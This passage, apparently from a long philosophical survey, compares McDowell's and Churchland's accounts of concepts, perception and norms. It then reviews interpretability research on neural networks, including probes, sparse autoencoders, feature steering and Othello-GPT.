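Followers of Wittgenstein have tried to say more by appealing to training. Adults first get a child to produce the right words in the right situations, and understanding follows later. Meredith Williams adds that a child's first utterances count as judgements and requests only because adults treat them as such. Fodor and Lepore found this unintelligible as an account of how a creature without a mind could learn. Treating the utterances this way explains why adults persist, but it does not explain what changes in the child, since dogs whose owners talk to them in the same way for years learn less.

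Bakhurst agrees with the German philosopher Sebastian Rödl that "training" poorly describes what parents and infants do, and turns instead to Tomasello and the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In Vygotsky's best-known example, an infant reaches for something too far away, and his mother sees what he wants and hands it to him. The infant comes to direct the movement at her, and the failed grasp becomes pointing. According to Tomasello, children can share attention and aims with another person from around their first birthday, but take until about three to become comfortable with the norms of a group. The child is thus an active partner well before she can give reasons.

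Bakhurst concludes that McDowell must revise his picture of the transformation but need not abandon it. The revision makes the child's progress easier to understand, because she no longer goes from mere conditioning to reasons in one step. It also makes it misleading to call a one-year-old a "mere animal", since the abilities that prepare her for reasons are already social.

### Skilled coping

Even adults who can give reasons often act without thinking about them. In 2005 Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and prominent critic of early artificial intelligence, accused McDowell of believing in a "Myth of the Mental", the idea that concepts are present in everything we do. Dreyfus thought this true of beginners, who follow rules and consider their options, but not of experts. Koons quotes a passage in which Dreyfus and his brother Stuart write that experienced pilots no longer feel that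 they are flying a plane and simply experience flying.

The brothers' best evidence came from chess. They asked Julio Kaplan, an international master, to play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than matched his opponent, although the adding left him little attention to analyse the position. This uncontrolled demonstration tested only one player, but it suggests that a strong player can find good moves without deliberating.

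Dreyfus used artificial neural networks to explain how this could work. A trained network handles new cases without looking up a rule or a stored example, and an expert's past experience might likewise change how situations affect her. But Dreyfus did not conclude that the networks of the time were experts. He and his brother had used the story of a network meant to detect tanks to argue that a machine will generalise as we do only if it shares our needs and our kind of body.

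McDowell replied in *What Myth?* (2007) that Dreyfus had a mistaken idea of concepts, because he assumed that acting rationally means standing back from a situation and applying general principles to it. McDowell agreed that experts seldom do this, but he had never thought that rationality required it. In Aristotle's account, a person of good judgement sees what to do in a particular situation and may have no principle to cite.

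In another response that year, McDowell compared a person catching a frisbee with a dog doing the same. Their movements may be very similar, and neither deliberates. But if someone asks the person why she caught it, she can answer, even if she only says that she felt like it. McDowell took her answer to express knowledge of what she was doing that she already had as she caught the frisbee.

Dreyfus also cited Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees baseball player who began to throw badly to first base when he had time to think about it. Dreyfus took this to show that thinking interferes with skill. McDowell answered that attending to one's arm movements interferes with skill, and that Knoblauch was using his concept of throwing to first base just as much when he threw well. McDowell's answer seems right about the example, but it makes his claim hard to test, since he can explain both fluent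 and clumsy behaviour by concepts.

The two men's views had moved closer by 2013, when Joseph Schear's collection *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World* continued the debate. They agreed that experts act without deliberation and can usually say something about what they have done. They still disagreed about whether this ability shapes the action itself or is used only afterwards. What experts say afterwards cannot settle this, because people sometimes invent plausible reasons for what they did. McDowell's view therefore depends less on experts' reports than on his claim that acting intentionally involves knowing what one is doing.

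### The revision of 2009

In the Münster lecture, McDowell had said that the content of an experience just is the content of a possible judgement. He withdrew this claim in *Avoiding the Myth of the Given*, which he included in his 2009 collection *Having the World in View*. He now held that the content of experience is conceptual but not propositional, so it doesn't have the form of a claim that something is the case.

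In one of his examples, a birdwatcher looking at a bird in plain view sees, without having to infer it, that it is a cardinal. Someone who knows nothing about birds looks from the same position and cannot tell what it is. On the earlier view, their experiences would seem to differ in content, since only the birdwatcher's would contain the claim that this is a cardinal. McDowell now thought that the bird might look the same to both of them. The birdwatcher's ability to recognise cardinals lets her know more from the same experience, and need not add anything to its content.

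McDowell called what they share "intuitional" content, after Kant's word for what the senses present to us. It includes the bird's shape, size, colour and position, all in one view. A judgement, by contrast, puts together elements that a speaker could express in separate words. The viewer can pick out an aspect of what she sees and judge that the bird is red or has a crest. If she has no word for an aspect, she can introduce one, perhaps by saying "that shade".

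The revision removes part of Pietroski's objection. If an experience presents a barking dog but contains no claim about it, we no longer have to decide whether we see that Fido barks or that Rex barks. The revision also makes the fineness of colour experience less of a problem, because a person needn't already have used a concept for each shade she can see. But it reopens the question of how experience justifies a belief, which seemed easy to answer when both had the same content. McDowell answers that seeing a red bird makes the bird available to a person, and this entitles her to judge that it is red without inference.

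McDowell has also come closer to Evans, since both now distinguish what experience presents from the claims we make about it. He insists that intuitional content is still conceptual, because it has the same kind of unity as a judgement and every aspect of it is suited to become part of one. A cat watching the same cardinal also sees the bird, perhaps very well, but McDowell does not credit the cat with an intuition in this sense because it could never judge that the bird is red.

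## The two positions set against each other, 1994–2026

Churchland would describe the cat and the birdwatcher in the same terms. Both have learned to sort what they see, and the sight of the cardinal corresponds to a point in each one's activation space. The birdwatcher's space probably has more distinctions, and she can attach a word to the point, but on this view she and the cat have the same kind of seeing.

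Churchland and McDowell do not seem to have debated this question with each other, and mostly commentators have compared their positions. Atytalla (2019), in *On the Explanatory Limits of Concepts and Causes*, points out that Churchland wrote his doctorate under Sellars and took something very different from him than McDowell did. They also differ over Kant. *Plato's Camera* opens with a sketch of Kant's view in which a person has one space of possible experiences and another of possible judgements, and Churchland replaces these with hundreds or thousands of activation spaces. Atytalla objects that Kant never separated experience from judgement like this. McDowell certainly doesn't read Kant that way, since he thinks the same capacities are at work in seeing that it is raining and in judging that it is. Churchland's criticism of Kant is therefore not a reply to McDowell, even indirectly.

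Atytalla also says that Sellars's scientific image is presented as a rival to our everyday image of ourselves, and that Churchland thinks the scientific image has won while McDowell thinks it has lost. This fits Churchland but makes McDowell sound more hostile to science than he is, since he only denies that science describes the whole of nature. Churchland and McDowell disagree about how much a complete and true description of the brain would leave out.

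### Whether "ought" reduces to good functioning

McDowell argued in 1985 that no account of which states cause which others settles what a person ought to conclude. Sellars had made a similar claim in 1956. Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, quotes his warning that it is "a radical mistake" to think we can analyse facts about knowledge completely into facts of other kinds. Sellars compared this mistake to the naturalistic fallacy in ethics, the name the English philosopher G. E. Moore gave in 1903 to attempts to define "good" by a word such as "pleasant". If "good" meant "pleasant", nobody could sensibly ask whether a pleasant thing is good, but people often ask this. Similarly, if a neuroscientist finds that a change in a man's brain made his predictions more accurate, we can still ask whether the man's evidence justified the change.

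Moore's argument shows at most that "ought" doesn't mean the same as any phrase about brains, and Churchland never said that it did. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. For example, people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was.

Churchland argued in 1981 that logical relations are not in themselves normative. He thought an "ought" enters into the laws of folk psychology only because we value the patterns they describe, whereas nobody thinks a gas ought to obey the arithmetic of the gas law. He added that our present idea of good reasoning, which is mainly about sentences, may give way to a better one. Sachs (2018), in *In Defense of Picturing*, finds the basis for this in Churchland's 1979 book. An infant's learning is a good example of healthy intellectual development, yet the infant has no sentences. If adult learning is the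 same process, the standards that apply to sentences can't be the most basic ones. Churchland hoped for a general science of "epistemic engines", systems that use the information they have to extract more from their surroundings, and thinking well would mean doing this well.

This would give "ought" a place in nature, as when we say that a heart ought to pump. Atytalla describes marine bacteria with internal magnets that work like compass needles. In the northern hemisphere the magnets guide the bacteria downwards, away from oxygen that harms them. If someone holds a bar magnet the wrong way round beside the water, the bacteria swim up and may die. It seems fair to say the magnets have misled them, although bacteria do not reason.

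But an animal can function well while getting things wrong. Suppose one in twenty of the shadows that pass over a rabbit belongs to a hawk. The rabbit uses 1 unit of energy if it runs for cover, and loses 1,000 if it stays put when there is a hawk. Staying put then loses it 1,000/20 = 50 units on average, so a well-functioning rabbit runs from every shadow. If its inner state represents that a hawk is there, the state is false nineteen times out of twenty, and nothing is wrong with the rabbit. A person who concluded each time that there was a hawk would be reasoning badly, even if running were sensible.

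Churchland could answer that the rabbit's state represents only a risk of hawks. He could also say that the function that matters for thinking is building an accurate map, regardless of what helps the animal survive. The second answer is probably his best, but accuracy is one of the standards that the appeal to function was supposed to explain.

McDowell is therefore right that a description of good functioning doesn't say what someone ought to conclude. But it doesn't follow that a person who reasons well has some feature that science cannot describe. Sellars accepted that norms are irreducible without drawing that conclusion. Churchland, for his part, has not said what the better standards are, and he relies on the existing ones when he asks readers to accept his theory because the evidence favours it. His parallel with vital spirit shows that this isn't self-contradictory, but he has yet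 to show that anyone can do without the existing standards.

### Explaining and enabling

McDowell can accept everything neuroscientists discover and still say that it only explains what enables us to understand. Someone on Churchland's side may distrust this reply, because a vitalist in 1900 could have said that metabolism merely enables an organism to be alive, and that being alive consists in something else. Yet the explanation of metabolism turned out to be a large part of an account of life itself. Calling an explanation "enabling" may just mean that we have not yet accepted it as a reduction.

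McDowell's best answer is that some things consist partly in their relations to things outside them. A chemist can analyse every fibre of a banknote and still not know whether it is money, because a perfect forgery has the same fibres. The note is money because of who printed it and what people will give for it. If understanding a word consists partly in being answerable to reasons and to other speakers, even a complete description of the brain alone will not include it.

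This is a good reason not to look for understanding only inside the skull. It is less effective against reduction in general, because we can add the printing press and the shops to the description of the banknote. Morgan and Piccinini argue that neuroscientists explain mental capacities as other biologists explain digestion or growth, by showing how parts work together at several levels of organisation. On their account, as Sachs summarises it, a brain structure represents something if it meets these conditions:

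- It shares some of the thing's structure.
- Information reaches it from the thing.
- The animal can use it to deal successfully with the thing.

The last condition already goes beyond the brain to what the animal does in its surroundings.

Morgan and Piccinini admit that representations in this sense also exist in mindless systems such as plants, so scientists still have to identify the kind that is distinctive of minds. This supports McDowell to some extent, since finding representations in the brain does not by itself explain thought. But they consider explaining thought a task that research has not yet finished, whereas he thinks more research of the same kind could never finish it.

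The distinction between what enables understanding and what constitutes it does not rule out a reduction. McDowell begs the question only if he assumes that all neuroscientific findings belong on the enabling side. To avoid assuming this, he needs his argument that reasons are irreducible. But that argument is about what normative words mean, so it leaves open whether a wider science of brains, behaviour and communities could explain what understanding consists in.

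### Concepts without language

Churchland's argument from infancy has an evolutionary counterpart, which Sachs takes from a 2009 paper. Animals thought well or badly long before anybody spoke, and the standard for good thinking was closer to a map's usefulness than to a sentence's truth. Now that we can call sentences true or false, we easily overlook how much of our thinking is still of this older kind. McDowell ties concepts to the ability to assess reasons, which he thinks people acquire with language. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus’s Challenge*, finds that Robert Brandom and even Dreyfus share the assumption that only language users have concepts.

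Griffin's *Brandom and the brutes* (2018) collects evidence against this assumption. In one experiment, researchers trained honeybees to collect food from a platform in the middle of a lake. Back at the hive, the bees performed the dance that tells others where food is, but no other bees flew out. When the researchers towed the platform to the far shore, many did. The obvious interpretation was that the bees in the hive knew where the lake was and didn't believe there was food on it. Griffin doesn't rest his case on this experiment, which is sensible because Margaret Wray and colleagues ran a similar test in 2008 and found that bees did not reject dances for a place on the water.

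Apes provide better evidence. In 2004 the psychologist Josep Call hid food in one of two cups and shook the empty one, and some apes then chose the other cup. They seem to have reasoned that the food was in one of the two cups and not in the shaken one, so it was in the other, a form of argument that was hard to explain with Churchland's prototypes. But an ape that simply avoids empty cups would make the same choice.

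Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey found a way to separate these explanations in a 2016 study of children. They hid one reward in each of two pairs of cups. When the experimenter showed that one cup was empty, its partner had to contain a reward, while each cup in the other pair had only an even chance of containing one. A child who just avoided the empty cup and chose at random from the other three would pick its partner one time in three. Children of three and older reliably picked the partner, but children of two and a half did not. Griffin cites the study as evidence of inference before language, but it is weak evidence for that because three-year-olds already talk. It doesn't show that the inference depends on language either, because many other abilities develop at the same age.

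Griffin's more general complaint is that Brandom treats what we need in order to ascribe a belief as what a creature needs in order to have one. We may need language to say exactly what a dog believes about a rabbit, but the dog may not need language to believe it. Griffin adds that very experienced human hunters often cannot explain what they are doing. McDowell can answer the example of the hunters because he asks people to say very little about their reasons, but he still has to explain why an animal that can say nothing has no concepts at all.

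One way to make progress is to broaden the definition of "concept". The American philosopher Elisabeth Camp counts a representation as a concept if a creature can recombine it systematically with others and use it spontaneously, not only in response to something present. Her definition keeps much of Evans's requirement but doesn't tie concepts to language. An ape that thinks of a tool in another place and works out how to use it would partly meet this definition. Temple accepts it but thinks it can't explain what is special about human reasoning. He therefore proposes that creatures first have representations, then concepts, and finally the ability to assess their own representations.

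Temple's proposal seems better than either man's view. McDowell gives good reasons to think that creatures who can assess their reasons differ from those who can't, but he concludes that the latter lack concepts only by counting this ability as part of having a concept. Churchland's evidence of continuity doesn't show that language merely adds labels to what an animal already had. Language also lets a person say why she believed something and learn from someone else that her reason was poor.

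### Maps and openness

Churchland holds that a brain's states are about the world because the brain contains maps whose structure matches that of real domains. McDowell thinks that when a person sees that it is raining, she takes in the fact itself, with no map or other stand-in between her and the rain. He also warns, in a passage that Atytalla quotes, against trying to picture our thought "from sideways on", with our concepts inside a boundary and the world outside it.

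Somebody has to look at both a map and its domain to find out whether they match. A neuroscientist can do this for a rat in a maze, because she can see the maze and record from the rat's brain. But she sees the maze with her own concepts and can't step outside all of them at once. McDowell infers that we can understand how thought bears on the world only from inside our own thinking.

Churchland can reply that another scientist could study her the way she studies the rat. An eye doctor needs eyes to examine a patient, but what he learns about eyes is also true of his own. The map theory could likewise be true of the people who discovered it, even though they had to use their maps to do so. This reply seems right. McDowell's warning would count against the theory if it were meant to reassure someone who doubted all her beliefs at once, but Churchland wants to explain how brains work.

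McDowell's account has more trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose one woman sees a lemon and another sees a perfect wax copy in the same light. The same pattern of light reaches their eyes, so vision scientists would normally say that their visual systems are in the same kind of state. According to McDowell, only the first woman takes in the fact that a lemon is there. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 2005 that vision science had refuted this sort of view. McDowell replied in 2010 that the science describes the visual system, whereas seeing is something a person does, and whether she sees a lemon depends on whether there is one. As with the banknote and the forgery, two cases can match internally and still differ. His reply is consistent, but it again relies on his distinction between a person and the mechanism that enables her to see. To explain why both women reach out with equal confidence,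 he will need to appeal to the state that their visual systems share.

Churchland's map theory explains degrees of accuracy better than McDowell's view does, and it applies to animals without adjustment. But it doesn't determine what a map is for, so it doesn't always settle whether a mismatch is an error. McDowell can say that a belief is wrong if what it claims is not a fact, but he takes for granted that the belief is about that supposed fact. Sellars would have said that both men try to explain too much with a single relation between mind and world.

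### Maps in the brain, norms in the community

In the essay where he first distinguished picturing from signifying, Sellars imagined a robot that sends out radiation and records the reflections on a tape. It adds conclusions to the tape by deduction and induction, and uses them, together with some built-in resolutions, to guide its movements. As the robot wanders, the tape becomes a more detailed picture of its surroundings. Sellars thought we could explain the robot's success by how well the structure on the tape corresponds to the structure of those surroundings, though we might be tempted to say that the robot knows more and more facts.

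Sachs takes the robot as a model for animal brains and argues that philosophers should stop expecting picturing to do what signifying does. He agrees with Churchland that brains contain maps that are not like sentences, and with McDowell's side that meaning, reference and truth belong to the practice of giving reasons. McDowell had worried that without conceptual experience the world would not constrain our thinking. Sachs thinks the causal relation between brain maps and the environment provides that constraint. McDowell does not accept this. In Valencia's account, he thinks the world constrains us within the space of reasons, when we see how things are, so no norm-free relation is necessary.

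Sachs takes the details of picturing from predictive processing, the theory that each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and learns from its errors. In a simplified example, a higher level predicts an activity of 10 and the actual activity is 14, so it receives an error of 4. If it corrects its prediction by half the error, it predicts 12 next time, then 13, and so on. In fog, when the signal is less reliable, it might correct by only a tenth and predict 10.4. Over many such corrections, the brain comes to model whatever regularly causes its signals.

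But a brain that learns this way mostly models what matters for action. On this account, a frog may well picture a passing fly as something to snap at, not as an insect of a certain kind. Ruth Millikan, another of Sellars's heirs, calls representations that both describe and direct "pushmi-pullyu" representations. A honeybee's dance, for example, conveys where the food is and sends other bees there. In *The Role of Picturing in Sellars’s Practical Philosophy*, Koons and Sachs (2022) raise the problem that a picture sounds static, while picturing is supposed to guide action. Pushmi-pullyu representations may help with this problem, but Sachs accepts that they also have a drawback, which is that the brain no longer contains the neat correspondence with the world that Sellars wanted, or the portrait of objective features that Churchland describes.

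Sachs thinks people can do better than frogs because they compare their expectations. Two people carrying a table downstairs may expect different things at the landing, and if they don't notice and settle the difference, somebody will get hurt. As cooperation becomes more complicated, people need public standards for correcting one another's predictions and their own. Sachs credits this way of combining predictive processing with conversation to a 2015 lecture by the American philosopher Bryce Huebner, who published his own account in *Picturing, Attending, and Signifying* (2018). Sachs admits that nobody has yet explained how some animals evolved the ability to hold each other to account.

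Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) is the most detailed account of what this ability involves. Brandom is an inferentialist, so he explains the meaning of a sentence by its role in giving and asking for reasons. If a woman says that a cloth is red, she commits herself to its being coloured and loses the right to say that it is green all over, and others may ask her how she knows. Her listeners keep track of these commitments and rights, much as players keep score in a game. A parrot that says "red" at the right moments takes on no commitments, so it hasn't said that anything is red.

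Brandom concludes that norms exist first of all in what people do when they treat each other's moves as correct or incorrect. He reaches this view by rejecting two simpler ones. The first view is that reasoning correctly means following explicit rules. If it did, we would need further rules for applying those rules, and so on. Griffin credits this point to Lewis Carroll, in whose 1895 dialogue a tortoise accepts every premise Achilles offers, including the premise that the others imply the conclusion, and still asks why it should accept the conclusion. The second view is that reasoning correctly means behaving in a regular way. But a cashier who adds correctly up to fifty and gives five as the answer to every larger sum is perfectly regular. To call her answers to the larger sums wrong, we have to say which regularity she ought to follow.

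The cashier is a problem for Churchland too, because a description of her brain would fit her actual habit exactly. He could appeal to what she was trained to do, but her training also covered only some sums and can be continued in more than one way. Brandom doesn't claim to have reduced "ought" to anything else, since he thinks people can also be wrong in what they treat as correct. He agrees with McDowell on this, but is closer to Churchland on perception. He thinks perception begins with a trained response that an animal or a machine could also have, and that this response becomes an observation only through its place in inference. Temple argues that this leaves us with two kinds of awareness, one shared with animals and one made of claims, and that neither contributes anything to the other. McDowell's idea of conceptual experience was meant to prevent this separation.

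A whole community can also be wrong, as people were when they all took whales for fish. Brandom tries to explain this by separating what a person is actually committed to from what she or anyone else thinks she is committed to. Griffin is not persuaded, and the separation seems to presuppose the objective standard it was meant to explain. A person's bodily expectations can also be wrong without a community being involved. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to an earlier book by Sachs describes what he calls "habitual normativity", the norms that belong to our bodily habits towards the things we perceive. If someone lifts an empty jug that she expected to be full, her arm flies up, and she adjusts her grip without considering a reason. Here contact with the world corrects us more directly, though a cat could adjust in the same way.

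### From a cell's membrane to a person's reasons

Atytalla tries to bring McDowell's second nature and Churchland's biology together by starting with much simpler creatures. A cell's membrane lets some substances through more easily than others. Atytalla thinks an animal is similarly selective about information, a property he calls differential availability. An eagle and a beaver may live in the same forest, but trees that are good for building a dam stand out only to the beaver.

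Human beings can change what stands out for them. A carpenter can teach an apprentice to notice features of wood that he had always overlooked, whereas a beaver can never teach an eagle about dams. Learning new concepts lets the apprentice respond to more of the world, which Atytalla describes as opening new holes in his membrane. Atytalla concludes that second nature grows out of biology but is a different kind of thing. He agrees with Churchland that humans are continuous with other organisms, and with McDowell that norms are something new. He rejects McDowell's claim that philosophers need no theory of how biology leads to second nature.

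The proposal describes the growth of concepts quite well but is less convincing about how they begin. The carpenter can teach the apprentice because the apprentice already understands instructions and can ask why the grain matters. Selective response is common in nature, and even rusting iron shows it. A living thing differs from the iron because it needs some of what it lets in, so it can be harmed if it responds wrongly. This explains the bacteria and their magnets, but Atytalla still has to explain how a creature gets from needing to respond correctly to asking whether it has.

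### Leaving reasons and causes to themselves

The philosopher Huw Price thinks we can often avoid asking how reasons arise from nature. He distinguishes two things that people call representation. A fuel gauge represents the level of petrol because its needle varies with the level. The sentence "Seven is a prime number" represents something in the sense that it can be a premise or a conclusion, but it needn't vary with anything in our surroundings. According to Sachs, Price uses this distinction to reject the assumption that every meaningful statement corresponds to some part of the natural world. Claims about what someone ought to believe can then be meaningful, and even true, without corresponding to anything an instrument could detect.

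Price also distinguishes two kinds of naturalism. An object naturalist starts with the world that science describes and asks where minds and meanings fit into it. A subject naturalist starts with human beings as natural creatures and asks why they talk about such things. Churchland looked for beliefs in the world that science describes and didn't find them, while McDowell broadened the concept of nature to include reasons. Price's approach raises the question of why McDowell needed to do this. If we can explain what people gain from talking about reasons, we may have no further question about whether reasons are part of nature.

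Price's challenge seems fair. McDowell could answer that nobody can describe talk about reasons correctly from outside, because an anthropologist who didn't know what a reason was would hear only noises. But an anthropologist can know what a reason is and still explain why humans started to discuss reasons. Price has not provided much of that explanation himself. Sachs complains that Price makes little use of anthropology, neuroscience or the study of evolution, and that this leaves him closer to Wittgenstein than to Sellars.

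Frances Egan, an American philosopher of cognitive science, applies a similar restraint to the brain in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). Suppose a circuit in the visual system receives the brightness of six neighbouring points, 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50, and subtracts each from the next. The results are 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0, and a scientist would say that the 40 represents an edge. If the same circuit were in the ear and received the loudness of a sound at six successive moments, it would do the same arithmetic, but the 40 would mark when the sound got louder. Egan concludes that the theory itself consists of the computation and its causes, and that talk of edges is a gloss that helps us see how the computation contributes to vision.

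As Chirimuuta explains, Egan thinks the theory and the gloss together reconstruct intentionality. The theory explains how a creature's activity is directed at relevant things around it, and the gloss adds definite content and the possibility of error. This agrees with McDowell's view that signals in the frog's optic nerve have only "as if" content. But Egan also writes that eliminativists are right in a sense, because notions such as content "will eventually drop out of the account" if science explains our cognitive capacities. McDowell would not say this about a person's thoughts.

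Chirimuuta agrees with Egan's doubts about reducing content to causes but not with what she infers from them. Neuroscientists look for causal relations and leave reasons out from the start, so they can't present the absence of reasons as a discovery. Chirimuuta thinks that if philosophers cause confusion by bringing reasons into causal explanations, as Egan believes, they also shouldn't use causal explanations to cast doubt on reasons.

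Churchland's imaginary alchemist could have used this defence. An astrologer might also say that astronomers look only for physical forces and so can't report that the stars have no meanings. Chirimuuta's argument therefore protects talk of reasons from one kind of attack, but doesn't show that it is worth keeping. But astronomers can work without horoscopes, whereas a neuroscientist who claims that her recordings support one model of the brain over another is already giving a reason.

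## What the insides of large networks show about concepts, 2013–2026

Neuroscientists can record from only a small fraction of the cells in a living brain. With an artificial network, a researcher can read every activation, change any of them, and run the same input again. Researchers have done this with networks far larger than those Churchland wrote about, so we can check whether these larger networks have the structure he predicted.

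### Brown's case for Churchland

In *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Matthew Brown, who wrote his doctorate under Churchland, argues that Churchland's framework is the right starting point for thinking about large language models. Churchland worked out his account of concepts for artificial networks, on the assumption that brains are similar. If that assumption is wrong, the account could fail for brains and still hold for the networks. Brown also thinks people who confidently deny that a language model can reason or know anything often rely on folk psychology. They say it doesn't reason because reasoning must follow logical norms, and that it knows nothing because it has no model of the world. If Churchland is right, reasoning is the transformation of vectors, and the activation space is the model of the world.

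This shows how Churchland would classify language models but gives no new reason to accept the classification. An obvious objection is that he wrote about much older networks, whereas language models use the transformer, a design from 2017. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector. At every layer, a procedure called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" should take in more from "class" than from "student". Suppose that "class" has the vector (0.2, 0.9) and "student" has (0.8, 0.1), and that attention gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The mixture is (0.32, 0.74), which is four times as far from "student" as from "class". After many layers, the model gives a probability to every possible next token.

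Brown considers the new design philosophically insignificant, because it still represents things with layers of units and weighted connections. That seems mostly right, but the design complicates the idea that a concept is a region. In the sonar network, an echo produced one point in one hidden layer. In a transformer, the word "class" produces a different point at every layer, and those points change when the sentence is about social class. Anyone looking for the concept's region has to decide which layer to examine and which uses of the word to include.

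The other difference is that Churchland's networks mostly received images or sounds, while many language models have received only text. Brown replies that human language has its own structure and also contains a lot of human knowledge, so a network trained on it should acquire maps of both. But the network gets its knowledge of the world secondhand, through a medium that Churchland often criticised. A follower of Churchland should therefore expect it to have a good map of how people write about cats, and treat how accurately that map represents cats as a separate question.

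### Word vectors and probes

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and two colleagues trained a language network to predict words, which gave each word a vector. Even in this fairly simple network, similar differences in meaning often corresponded to similar differences between vectors. To use invented numbers, if "man" is (1, 1), "woman" is (1, 3) and "king" is (4, 1), then king − man + woman = (4, 3), and the nearest word should be "queen". The method correctly answered almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogies, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?" But the search usually excludes the words in the question, and without this rule the nearest word is often just "king".

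Later researchers use probes to find out what a network keeps track of while it processes a sentence. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a finished network, without changing the network. For example, a language model has to keep track of the plural subject to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", because the nearest noun is singular. A researcher can train a probe on the activations from many such sentences to tell plural subjects from singular ones. The simplest kind, a linear probe, adds up weighted activations, like the animal unit in the toy network. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about grammatical number.

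However, a probe may detect something other than what the researcher intended. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a test of probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They had probably learned to detect something that usually goes with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

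### Splitting activations into features

Churchland expected concepts to be patterns over many units, but some researchers have hoped to find a single unit for each concept. David Bau and colleagues looked for such units in image-recognition networks in 2017. They used photographs in which people had marked the objects, and compared the area that activated a unit with the area of, say, an aeroplane. Their score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. If each covers 100 squares of a grid and they share 8, the score is 8/192, or about 0.04.

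This was enough for Bau and colleagues to count a unit as a match. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, considers this threshold surprisingly low and points out that even their best examples reached only about 0.3. In the network they considered easiest to interpret, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while up to 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units made the network only about 8% worse on average at recognising the relevant class, but 50% worse in one case. These results support Churchland against anyone who expected one unit per concept.

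Single units also respond to unrelated things. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) mentions a unit that responds to both cats and cars. A possible explanation is that the network has more features to represent than it has units, so it gives them overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two units could represent three features by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activation vector is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so setting negative numbers to zero leaves only the first feature. If the first two features are present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and each of them comes out at about half strength. The arrangement therefore works well only when few features are present at once.

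A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to find these directions. It passes an activation vector from the first network through a much larger layer, then reconstructs the original vector. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and the use of many units of the large layer at once, so the autoencoder learns to describe each vector by a few features. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used the method to split a layer of 512 units in a small language model into 4,096 features, many of which responded to something recognisable, such as Arabic script.

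The following year, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. But the set was incomplete. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. A larger autoencoder also tends to split a feature found by a smaller one into several. We therefore can't use the method to count the network's concepts.

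### Changing a feature and watching the output

A network may carry information that it never uses. To find out whether it uses a feature, researchers change the feature and see whether the output changes. Suppose a network represents plural subjects with the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a sentence produces the vector (3, 1). The amount of "plural" in this vector is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times the direction gives (1.44, −1.08), which contains no "plural" but is otherwise unchanged. Millière and Buckner report that when Karim Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number in a language model in 2022, the model became worse at choosing the right verb form.

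Researchers can also strengthen a feature. When a team at Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but we can learn little from such an extreme value about what the feature does in ordinary use.

### A network that tracks a board

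The best-known case that combines these methods is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player who places a disc turns over any of the opponent's discs that lie in a straight line between it and another of their own, and a move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc. So to tell which moves are legal next from a list of the moves so far, one has to work out what the board looks like.

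Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, in order, without a description of the board or the rules. After training, the move it ranked highest was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with about 93% before training. Memorizing games doesn't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, did almost as well.

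The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time on an untrained network. To find out whether Othello-GPT used this information, the researchers altered its activations until the probe read a different board, for example one with a white disc in place of a black one. They then compared Othello-GPT's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. On average it got 0.12 squares wrong, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked just as well for boards that could never occur in a real game.

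Neel Nanda and two colleagues showed in the same year that linear probes can read the board after all, with an accuracy of over 99%, if one asks a different question. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to her opponent, not whether it is black or white. Simple algebra shows why this matters. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the other player, and let *t* be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black if *m* and *t* are equal. A linear probe that receives *m* and *t* calculates *am* + *bt* + *c*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

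- For the two ways of being black, *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0. Adding these gives *c* > 0.
- For the two ways of being white, *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0. Adding these gives *c* < 0.

No choice of weights can do both. The network had a simple representation of the board, but the researchers could not read it with a linear probe while they used their own categories.

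Millière and Buckner regard Othello-GPT as a good example of a world model in a minimal sense, because its internal structure corresponds to the board and its success depends on this correspondence. They add that later work suggests the network works out the board with many local and sometimes conflicting rules. They also note that there is no evidence it plays through possible continuations to find a winning one, although nobody had trained it to win. Even so, the result is about as close as anyone has come to Churchland's prediction that training produces an internal map. It is less certain that a model trained on ordinary text forms such a map, since few subjects have rules as strict as Othello's.

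### Whose concepts the methods find

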